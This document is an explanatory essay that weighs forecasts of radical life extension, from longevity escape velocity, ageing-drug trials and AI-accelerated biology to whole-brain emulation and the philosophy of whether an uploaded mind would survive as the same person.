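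risk after t years = m × e^((b − p)t)

If p is smaller than b, the person's risk still rises, but more slowly. If p equals b, the person's risk and remaining life expectancy stay the same from year to year, a condition called longevity escape velocity. Reaching it requires death rates at every age to fall by about 8.3% a year, or by 9.1% if the risk rises by 10% with each year of age.

The same formula applies to slower progress. Multiplying a person's risk of dying by e^(−p) gives them the risk of someone p ÷ b years younger. The table applies this to a group of 60-year-olds who have a 1% risk of dying this year.

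| Yearly fall in death rates | Ageing that medicine offsets each year | Age by which half the group has died |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 82 |
| 1% | 1.4 months | 84 |
| 2% | 2.8 months | 86 |
| 3% | 4.2 months | 88 |
| 5% | 7.1 months | 95 |
| 8.3% | 12 months | 129 |
| 10% | 14.6 months | Never |

Death rates among older people in rich countries have typically fallen by 1 to 2% a year, so medicine would have to improve at least four times as fast as it has. The formula breaks down in the last row. If the risk of death fell by 10% a year for ever, 59% of the group would never die, but only because the formula reduces the risk of car crashes and murder along with that of heart disease.

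Reaching the threshold would freeze each person's annual risk of death at its current level without making anyone younger, so it would help the young far more than the old. A young adult could expect to live for centuries more, but an 84-year-old with a risk of 8% would have an even chance of dying within nine years.

### De Grey's case for repair

De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, made this argument and put the threshold at about 10% a year. He compared ageing to walking off a cliff, where a weak jet pack only delays the landing but a strong enough one carries the person upwards. He complained that economists writing about longer lives had not even considered what would happen if death rates fell by more than 2% a year.

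De Grey expected such a leap from a change of method. Most researchers hoped to slow ageing with drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet, which lengthens life in many animals. He proposed letting the damage of ageing happen and repairing it periodically. He sorted the damage into seven types: lost cells, cells that don't die when they should, mutations in the cell nucleus, mutations in mitochondria (which supply the cell's energy), waste inside cells, waste between cells, and stiffening of the tissue that holds cells together. He claimed that therapies for all seven were foreseeable and needed no further conceptual breakthrough.

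The first therapies would not have to be very good. If they added 30% to healthy life, the first people treated would gain about 20 years, giving researchers time to develop better ones. People already frail when the first therapies arrived would probably live only 20 to 30 years longer than their parents, while people slightly younger might never become frail. De Grey concluded that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150.

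This fits badly with his suggestion in the same year that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. He thought human therapies were at least 25 years away and possibly 100, so that person would be at least 85 when the therapies arrived, in the age group he expected to benefit least.

The calculation also assumes that medicine cuts the risk of death by the same percentage at every age, and historically it has not. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *Compensation Effect of Mortality*, analysed life tables for 241 countries and regions. Where fewer people die young, the risk rises more steeply with age, and death rates in all these places converge at about 95 years. That age has barely changed since before the 1960s, despite large falls in mortality at younger ages. Progress of the usual kind therefore lowers the starting risk but raises b. However, Gavrilova and Gavrilov report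 treatments in mice that both lengthen life and slow the rise in risk, which they regard as promising.

### Kurzweil's four months

In a 2024 talk quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), Kurzweil said that medicine already makes up for part of each year that passes: "you lose a year, you get back four months." By the formula above, gaining four months a year would require death rates to fall by almost 3% a year at every age, which is faster than they have fallen historically.

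The figure does match the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy at birth. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, average lifespan in developed countries rose by about three years per decade, or 3.6 months a year, for most of that century. But life expectancy at birth rises whenever fewer babies and children die. If medicine saves one more newborn in every hundred, and that child lives to 80, life expectancy at birth goes up by almost ten months, but a 60-year-old gains nothing.

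In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 to 77 years between 1900 and 2000, while the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old rose from about 12 to 18 years. That is a gain of 3.6 months per calendar year for newborns and about three weeks for 65-year-olds.

A second source of confusion is that remaining life expectancy falls by less than a year for each year lived, even without medical progress. An American who lives from 65 to 66 loses only eight or nine months of it, three or four months less than the year lived, because the average at 65 includes people who die before 66.

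Kurzweil (2024), *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, an extract from his latest book, avoids both problems by defining escape velocity in terms of *remaining* life expectancy. By that measure, present progress adds one to three months a year, which leaves a larger gap to escape velocity.

Kurzweil's date for escape velocity has also moved. In 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that it would arrive in five years, by 2029, according to The Independent's *Google’s AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction*. In a 2025 lecture he said "roughly 2032", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. He repeated 2032 in an interview reported in June 2026 by The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, and now put the time medicine gives back at about five months.

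The new date lies within the wider range that he also gave in 2024. Still, in less than two years he has postponed his forecast about the human body by three years, while keeping his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity. An earlier forecast about the body failed outright. Becker (2025) recalls in *More Everything Forever*, a book critical of such predictions, that in 2009 Kurzweil expected technology to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

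### The slowdown in life expectancy

The demographer James Vaupel was optimistic about long lives, but far less so than Kurzweil or de Grey. In O'Neill (2004), *In Methuselah's Mould*, he said that life expectancy had risen by 2.5 years per decade since 1840 and would continue to do so. Japanese women, who then had the highest life expectancy at 85, might reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500". At that steady rate, life expectancy rises by three months a year and never reaches the twelve months a year needed to outrun ageing. Even this forecast now looks high, since it implied that Japanese women's life expectancy would reach 90 by 2024, when it was actually 87.1.

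In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow and that the average was unlikely to exceed about 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a test of that prediction in the journal Nature Aging, using data from 1990 to 2019 for Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United States.

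Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of only six and a half years over the period studied, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made most of their gains recently. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports the study's estimates that an average of 5.1% of newborn girls and 1.8% of newborn boys will reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, the estimates are only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys.

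Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated that raising life expectancy by one year would require all death rates to fall by 9.5% for men (from 82 to 83) and 20.3% for women (from 88 to 89). The men's figure is close to the 8.3% that the Gompertz law implies. The women's is more than twice as high, so gains at the highest life expectancies are harder than the law implies.

Curing any single disease would add surprisingly little to life expectancy. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky estimates the gain at about three years for cancer and four and a half for heart disease. Curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy at birth only to about 90, because ageing bodies would soon fail in some other way. The Gompertz law gives nearly the same result for cancer, which causes roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries. Cutting a person's risk of death by a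 quarter gives them the risk of someone 3.3 years younger. To stay at escape velocity, medicine would have to achieve the equivalent of curing cancer every 3.3 years, indefinitely.

#### What the replies dispute

De Grey accepts the data but rejects the paper's title, "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century". He says the evidence shows that lives will not lengthen much without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, which nobody disputes, but gives no reason to think such breakthroughs implausible. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born, says the paper changes nothing about their bet, because both men always assumed reaching 150 would take a breakthrough.

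Harvard ageing biologist William Mair adds in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that between 1990 and 2019 nobody used a treatment designed to slow ageing. So data from those years cannot show what such a treatment would do. Olshansky largely agrees and calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall".

These replies work better for de Grey's forecast than for Kurzweil's, because de Grey always relied on a new kind of medicine, while Kurzweil relies on a trend that is supposed to be accelerating already. Computing became many thousands of times cheaper between 1990 and 2019, and biologists used it heavily. If that were enough to speed up gains in lifespan, some sign of it should have appeared in the longest-lived countries.

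Following people born in the same year gives the same result as Olshansky's figures, which describe a hypothetical person who spends a whole life under one year's death rates and can be distorted by a bad year. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to forecast how long people in 23 rich countries will live, grouped by birth year. In the leading country, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years per birth year for people born from 1900 to 1938. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no group is forecast to reach an average of 100.

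Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people whose lives were nearly complete. Some methods underestimated lifespans, but not by enough to explain the slowdown. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose deaths are already so rare that few are left to prevent. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the gains would still be well below their old pace.

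History gives the best reason to doubt that the slowdown is permanent. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in 2026, notes that many experts thought progress was exhausted in the 1960s, after the near-eradication of infectious disease, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. Life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. A similar advance against dementia or cancer could restore the old pace, but that was only about a quarter of escape velocity.

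### How long a body without ageing could last

Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, asked how long people would live if medicine cured every cause of ageing except somatic mutations. They first calculated that if nobody aged and everyone kept the death rate of a 30-year-old in Switzerland, about 1 in 2,500 a year, half the population would still be alive after 1,759 years.

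That figure depends heavily on the age at which the risk of death stops rising. If people kept the death rate of a Swiss 8-year-old, half would live more than 10,000 years. Efimov and colleagues chose 30 because the risk starts to rise steadily at about that age, and because 30-year-olds drive, work and take ordinary risks.

Efimov and colleagues then added somatic mutations, the DNA changes that build up in body cells throughout life. Most are harmless, but a few kill the cell. Using sequenced cells from donors of different ages, they estimated how many mutations a cell acquires each year and how likely each one is to be fatal. By these estimates, mutations kill about 0.24% of the brain's neurons and 0.26% of the heart's muscle cells each year.

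The liver can replace the cells it loses. In the model, a liver without help from stem cells lasts over 37,000 years, and the lining of the lungs lasts more than 4,000. Neurons and heart muscle cells hardly divide, so their losses accumulate. The typical brain fails after about 198 years, when it has lost roughly two fifths of its neurons, and the typical heart fails after about 212.

Efimov and colleagues model a population in which people die only from mutations in four organs and the ordinary risks of a 30-year-old. Half of that population dies by 156, though this median ranges from 146 to 194 depending on whether organs tend to fail together. About one person in 100,000 would reach 470. By their figures, half of Swiss people currently die by about 79, so curing every other cause of ageing would roughly double the median lifespan. Amodei's forecast of 150-year lives therefore requires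 curing nearly all of those other causes, and the much longer lives that Kurzweil and de Grey forecast also require a solution for mutations in the brain.

Efimov and colleagues call their result an upper bound because they leave out several harmful effects of mutations that would shorten the predicted lifespans. They ignore mutations that weaken a cell without killing it, and they assume the immune system clears all cancers beyond the low rate found in young adults.

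But the limit could be far too low because it depends on the chance that a mutation kills a cell. This is the hardest input to estimate, and the paper's value is near the top of the plausible range. Survival time is inversely proportional to this chance, so if fatal mutations were ten times rarer, the typical brain would last nearly 2,000 years. The result is still a good argument that irreplaceable cells would fail first, but a much weaker one for the figure of 156.

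The limit also depends on nobody finding a way to slow mutations or replace lost cells. Bowhead whales, which can live for about two centuries, accumulate mutations far more slowly than other mammals, so better maintenance than humans have is biologically possible. Efimov and colleagues think that replacing neurons may be the only way to live much beyond 150. New neurons would have to take over from old ones without destroying the memories and habits stored in the old connections. Because this is difficult, some forecasters prefer copying the mind into a computer.

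### The mice expected by 2014

In 2004, de Grey forecast a high probability that researchers would achieve "robust mouse rejuvenation" within ten years, given focused funding of perhaps $100 million a year. This meant starting treatment when mice of a long-lived strain had reached two thirds of their normal lifespan, and trebling the time they had left. Mice that normally lived three years, for example, would be treated from the age of two and live to five.

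The closest result by the deadline came in 2009 from a testing programme funded by the US National Institute on Aging. Researchers gave mice rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, starting at 600 days old, roughly the age de Grey had specified. Remaining life expectancy rose by 38% in females and 28% in males, compared with de Grey's target of a 200% increase.

Later results remain below the target. The American company Rejuvenate Bio reported in 2024 that it had given very old mice, aged 124 weeks, a set of genes that can return cells to a younger state. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, against 8.9 for untreated mice. This more than doubled their remaining life but added less than ten weeks. In 2023 a foundation led by de Grey began testing four treatments in combination on about 1,000 middle-aged mice, hoping to add a year to their average lifespan, but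 the gains fell well short of that.

De Grey can fairly reply that his funding condition was never met, since his organisations have usually had a small fraction of the money he asked for. The condition also makes the forecast hard to refute. Large sums later went into the biology of ageing through companies such as Calico, which Google founded in 2013, and Altos Labs, which started in 2022 with $3 billion. These companies have not produced a comparable mouse, but they mostly pursued their own ideas rather than his seven repairs, so this is evidence against quick success in general more than against his plan.

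Early results in simple organisms may not hold in mammals, as happened with resveratrol, a compound found in red wine. In 2003 the Harvard biologist David Sinclair's laboratory found that it lengthened the life of yeast by 70%. O'Neill's article, written in January 2004, describes a field "buzzing" with excitement and Sinclair's plans to test related compounds against diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. The programme that tested rapamycin later gave resveratrol to ordinary mice and found no increase in lifespan.

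Effects also tend to shrink in longer-lived animals. The biologist Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory made worms live six times as long as normal, but nothing comparable has worked in mice. De Grey himself argued in 2004 that a drug imitating a low-calorie diet would add about the same number of years to life in long-lived and short-lived species, rather than the same percentage. If he is right, a drug that gives a mouse an extra year might give a person little more than that.

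### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei bases his argument for rapid progress on the claim that most advances in biology come from a small number of powerful methods, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He estimates that researchers find about one major method a year. His argument does not depend on any particular therapy.

He then argues that more intelligence would produce these methods faster. A small group of researchers made many of them, often several each, which suggests that skill mattered more than luck or money. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists first saw the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but nobody realised for about 25 years that they could be used to edit genes. Millions of AI scientists working quickly might shorten such delays and increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold.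 From this he estimates that 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10.

Amodei does not expect a hundredfold increase, because other things limit what intelligence can do. His list includes:

- **The speed of the physical world:** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data:** Even a brilliant scientist cannot deduce facts that nobody has measured.
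- **Complexity:** Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead.
- **People:** Laws, clinical trials and habits slow the use of new discoveries.
- **The laws of physics:** No amount of intelligence can get round these.

He thinks intelligence can gradually work around the first four, for instance by designing laboratory experiments that replace slower ones in animals.

The CRISPR example supports him less than it seems to. The path from an odd bacterial sequence to an editing tool is obvious only in hindsight, because researchers in the 1980s had thousands of other odd observations that led nowhere. An AI would have to test many of them, which takes laboratory time. Thorstad uses the falling number of new drugs per dollar of research to argue against the intelligence explosion. That number fell even as gene sequencing became enormously cheaper, which also suggests that better methods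 alone have not been enough.

Amodei's argument that a lifespan of 150 would continue an existing trend has a more serious problem. He notes that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend" for a century's worth of progress. But those figures are for life expectancy at birth, and much of the rise came from saving children. Rich countries can't repeat that gain, because very few children die there now. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but de Grey's point about long-lived species makes that weak evidence for people.

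#### Why trials of ageing drugs are slow

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that drugs approved in the United States between 2011 and 2020 had taken an average of 10.5 years to go from their first human trials to approval. If the laboratory work before that takes five years and AI makes it ten times faster, the total falls from 15.5 years to 11. AI could still deliver ten times as many drugs at the end of the 11 years, but escape velocity depends on successive generations of treatment, each building on the results of the last.

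Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect the benefit. Trials of very effective treatments can be quick. For example, companies developed and tested the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year.

Whether this applies to ageing depends on what the treatment does. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would make the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every eight. Suppose researchers gave it to 10,000 people aged about 65, whose yearly risk of death is 1.5%, and gave a placebo to 10,000 others. After one year they would expect about 153 deaths in the treated group and 157 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even after five years, they would expect about 800 and 900 deaths, a difference only just large enough to be convincing.

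A treatment that repaired existing damage would produce a measurable benefit much sooner. If it immediately halved the risk of death, a one-year trial of the same size would record about 78 deaths instead of 157. Amodei's optimism about trials is therefore reasonable for the kind of therapy de Grey proposed, but much less so for drugs that slow ageing. Researchers could also measure ageing through blood tests or chemical marks on DNA instead of waiting for deaths, but they would first have to show that changing those measurements makes people live longer.

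Money is another obstacle. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have been trying to fund a six-year trial of whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so companies have little to gain from paying for the trial.

### What AI has sped up so far

Amodei's forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, so it cannot be tested yet. But the first drugs designed with AI show which stages of drug development AI shortens.

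Rentosertib is one of the best examples, because AI helped to choose both its target protein and the molecule itself. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company went from choosing the target to choosing the drug in about 18 months, a stage that usually takes several years. Human tests began in late 2021, and Nature Medicine published the results of a 71-patient trial in June 2025. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. By the time of publication, testing in people had taken about twice as long as finding the drug, and larger trials were still to come.

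Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers relied heavily on computer simulation, is further along. The Japanese company Takeda bought it in 2023 and in December 2025 reported success in two large final-stage trials. Other candidates have failed, including a drug that the company Recursion had found with AI for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels. Recursion abandoned it in 2025 after longer treatment showed no lasting benefit.

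The overall record suggests that AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing what they should do. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at the consulting firm BCG counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished first-stage trials, which mainly test safety. Of these, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Second-stage trials test whether a drug works, and only 4 of the 10 drugs that had finished them succeeded, which is about average. The numbers are small and reflect older AI. But the difficulty with ageing is choosing what a drug should do, because researchers still disagree about which changes in an old body cause the others.

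Kurzweil expects simulation to remove the delay. In his 2024 extract he predicted that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators would generate some key safety and efficacy data in hours rather than years, though he acknowledged that regulators would worry about missed dangers. In the 2026 interview he said trials on "simulated humans" would happen by 2030, letting computers go through all the possibilities by 2032.

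The US Food and Drug Administration took a step in this direction in April 2025, when it announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue. Replacing human trials is much harder, because a simulator has to learn from real results. Nobody has had decades of treatment against ageing, so there is no data on how people respond to it. This lack of data is the second limit on Amodei's list, and faster computers don't remove it.

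#### The first reprogramming trial

Partial cell reprogramming is the treatment that comes closest to de Grey's idea of rejuvenation. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Fully reprogramming cells inside a body would be disastrous, because they would lose their function and could form tumours. But switching the genes on briefly seems to restore some youthful behaviour to a skin cell without turning it into another type of cell.

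Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, received permission from the Food and Drug Administration in January 2026 to test this in people for the first time. Doctors inject a virus that carries three of the four genes into the eye. The company leaves out the fourth, c-Myc, because of its links to cancer. The patients have glaucoma or NAION, a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. The first stage mainly tests safety. Sinclair's laboratory had earlier restored sight in mice with damaged optic nerves.

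The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small, largely sealed off from the rest of the body and easy to examine. But because it is so small and isolated, the trial can reveal very little about lifespan. Success would show that reprogramming can repair a human nerve, which would matter a great deal to patients and support the idea that some damage from ageing is reversible. Treating a whole person would mean delivering the genes to the brain, the heart and every other vital organ, in doses that rejuvenate cells without causing cancer.

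## Copying a mind into a computer

Even medicine that stopped ageing would leave people exposed to accidents, and it would have to replace lost neurons without erasing the memories they held. Mind uploading, which means copying the information in a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer, would avoid both problems, because software does not age and people could store spare copies. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), lists back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the reasons to study the idea and is still the usual starting point for work on it.

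Uploading could fail because engineers never manage to copy a brain accurately enough, or because an accurate copy is a new person who only resembles the original.

### The four steps of brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which imitates what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that make the system do it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an AI model that has learned from somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory if the brain did.

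Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. The researchers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours.

1. Preserve and scan the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which destroys the brain. At present speeds, scanning one human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 microscopes.
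2. Turn the images into a wiring map, or connectome. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Experts correcting a sample of human cortex needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that pace, a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.
3. Add how each cell behaves, using recordings from living brains. The largest recordings follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse, little more than 1% of its brain. A probe that surgeons insert into a person's brain picks up about a hundred.
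4. Run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that this would take 10^18 calculations per second if only the signals between neurons matter, 10^22 if the model must follow electrical currents within each cell, and 10^25 if it must include the cell's chemistry.

The fastest supercomputers perform about 2 × 10^18 calculations per second, which already meets the lowest estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain. The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest because nobody knows which details of the brain a simulation must include. If the computing that a dollar buys kept growing by 30% a year, meeting the middle estimate would take about 35 years to become as cheap as meeting the lowest one is today.

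Preservation is the most advanced step. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize to a team that had preserved a whole pig brain with its synapses (the connections between neurons) intact. The team pumped in a chemical fixative before cooling the brain. The fixative kills the tissue, so nobody could revive such a brain, only scan it. Freezing is an older approach. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (ChinaTechNews, 2026, reprinted from MIT Technology Review) lists freezing brains in liquid nitrogen as one way technologists hope to keep a mind going after death. It is unclear whether frozen brains keep enough detail to copy.

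### How far the mapping has got

In 1986, biologists published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system, the 302 neurons of a millimetre-long roundworm, *C. elegans*. A map of a female fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*, 54.5 million connections.

The largest complete map so far, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, appeared in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how Google, the Janelia Research Campus and others spent a decade mapping the fly's more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Researchers can now compare complete maps of two flies to see how individuals differ, which matters for uploading because a copy has to capture what is particular to one person. A human brain has about 86 billion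 neurons, more than 500,000 times as many as the male fly.

| Brain | Neurons | Image data at 10-nanometre detail | Share mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million terabytes | About 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | Less than a millionth |

In 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so they can compare what many of the cells did with how they connect. But most of the map is software output that no one has checked. By January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

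The human map, from 2024, covers about a cubic millimetre of brain tissue that surgeons removed while treating a patient's epilepsy. Software found 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the tissue, and experts had fully corrected the software's reconstructions of 104 of the cells when the team released the map.

The number of neurons in the largest complete map has doubled about every 4.4 years since 1986. If that continued, the first complete map of a human brain would arrive in about 2110. Recent improvements suggest it could come much sooner. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human correction alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of Zanichelli's co-authors now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to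 make it easier to photograph, give each neuron its own colour code, and use AI to correct most of the tracing errors. The same writer thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within "the next few decades".

That schedule is for one brain, but uploading requires a new scan for every person. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so if the cost rose in proportion, each person's map would cost around $240 billion. The colour codes also depend on viruses that carry genes into living neurons, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying.

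### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscope images show where neurons connect but reveal little about how strongly one affects another. They miss most of the molecules that determine this, such as the receptors at each synapse. They also miss the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole regions behave. A map made from these images records the brain at one moment, but the brain rewires itself as it learns.

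A 2024 model of the fly brain made mostly accurate predictions from little more than a wiring map. Philip Shiu and his colleagues took over 127,000 neurons from the female map and gave every synapse the same basic strength, which they set using one well-studied feeding reflex. They assumed that neurons stay silent until stimulated, and left out most of the slower chemical signals. The model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming.

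This is good evidence that wiring determines much of what a brain does. It is weaker evidence for uploading, because feeding and grooming work much the same way in every fly, so average values are enough to model them. A person's memories probably depend on differences in strength between individual synapses, which the model ignored. The roundworm is another reason for caution, because forty years after the first map of its 302 neurons, models reproduce only some of its behaviour.

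Lifelike movement in a virtual body does not prove that a simulated brain is accurate. The company Eon Systems has joined a simulated fly connectome to a virtual body to imitate walking and grooming, according to the notes for Prosthetic Gods' podcast episode *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*. But earlier virtual flies walked convincingly under the control of artificial neural networks that had only learned to copy real flies.

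Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. They propose studying small animals to learn how a cell's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of human brains. Even if this worked, nobody would have a full recording of the original brain to check the copy against. Relatives could judge the copy by talking to it, but a model trained on the person's diary might also convince them.

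Computing is further ahead than brain data. A Chinese team has simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, and the simulation runs 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show single neurons, so the simulation is the size of a human brain but does not copy any particular person's brain.

### Kurzweil's merger with machines

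Kurzweil hopes to get the same result without slicing the brain. He expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will travel through the blood into the brain and connect the outer layers of the cortex to artificial neurons in the cloud. The artificial part would grow until it did nearly all of a person's thinking, so the death of the biological part would matter little.

The closest existing devices to a mind-copying machine are brain implants. The company Neuralink makes one with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the cortex. By early 2025 three paralysed people had used it to control computers for more than 4,900 hours, at up to 8 bits per second, though in one person some threads had slipped out of place. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials.

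These devices are a major advance for the people who use them, but they have about one electrode for every 16 million neurons in the cortex. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years since the 1950s. At that pace, recording the whole cortex would take about 120 years, starting from a thousand neurons. Optical methods have progressed faster, but they usually require genetic engineering and direct access to the brain.

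Robots in the blood are at an earlier stage. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's team at MIT attached microscopic electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the team used them to stimulate nearby neurons. This supports Kurzweil's idea that devices can reach the brain without surgery, but these stimulate a small region, and his plan requires billions of two-way links with individual neurons.

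Adding artificial neurons would not by itself make anyone immortal. If a person's childhood memories stayed in the biological brain, they would die with it, however large the rest of the mind had become. Kurzweil's route works only if the artificial part eventually takes over everything that matters. That makes it a form of gradual replacement, which raises the same doubts about whether the person survives.

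### Whether an upload would be conscious

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks whether an upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person as the original. Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists, including Chalmers, hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and therefore that a computer with the right organisation would be conscious too.

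Chalmers supports functionalism with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying she feels normal. If the final, artificial brain is not conscious, her consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded. A sudden end would mean a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. Fading would mean that at some stage she had lost, say, half her colour vision while sincerely insisting that everything looked the same. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her consciousness would probably last through the whole replacement.

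The argument makes functionalism more plausible but does not prove it. The chips reproduce whatever causes her reports, so her reports would stay the same whether or not her experience faded. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can accept that she would be badly mistaken about her own mind.

Another objection is that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Chalmers agrees about rain but says that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay based on a February 2026 talk, accuses believers in uploading of mistaking the map for the territory and puts the chance of immortality by this route at "basically zero". That confidence is justified only if consciousness, like wetness, depends on more than organisation, which is disputed.

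### Whether the copy would be you

The main argument against surviving an upload starts with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Chalmers calls the man who gets up afterwards BioDave and the upload DigiDave. They soon have different experiences, so they are two people and cannot both be Dave. BioDave has Dave's body and seems the natural one to keep Dave's house and friends, which suggests that he is Dave. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could make him Dave.

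Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. DigiDave would then be Dave if BioDave died and somebody else if BioDave lived. The drawback is that Dave's survival as DigiDave depends on what happens to another body.

The main argument for survival again relies on gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. If he survives each operation, the person with a wholly artificial brain at the end is still Dave. Anyone who denies this must say that replacing a tiny part of a brain can kill, or that Dave dies gradually. Both answers raise awkward questions about ordinary life, since the brain replaces much of its own matter over the years. Chalmers then imagines the process taking hours, minutes and finally an instant, and sees no obvious point at which Dave would stop surviving.

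Opponents can reply that the intermediate stages preserve the person. A ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one seems to remain the same ship, while a replica built in another yard seems to be a different one. The argument also works in reverse, because if an instant copy is a new person and speed makes no difference, gradual replacement kills the original person slowly. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain.

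In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is abstract, like a novel, which exists in every printed copy. You could then exist in many copies at once. The leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as one particular thing, so Goldwater thinks they rule out uploading.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. In one of his cases, surgeons move the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with her memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be her. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that she had survived, and it hardly seems as bad as death if the other half survives too. Parfit concluded that what matters is that somebody's memories, intentions and character continue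 from hers, which can be true of two people at once. On this view, what matters in Dave's survival is preserved in both BioDave and DigiDave, although they would still have to settle who owns his property.

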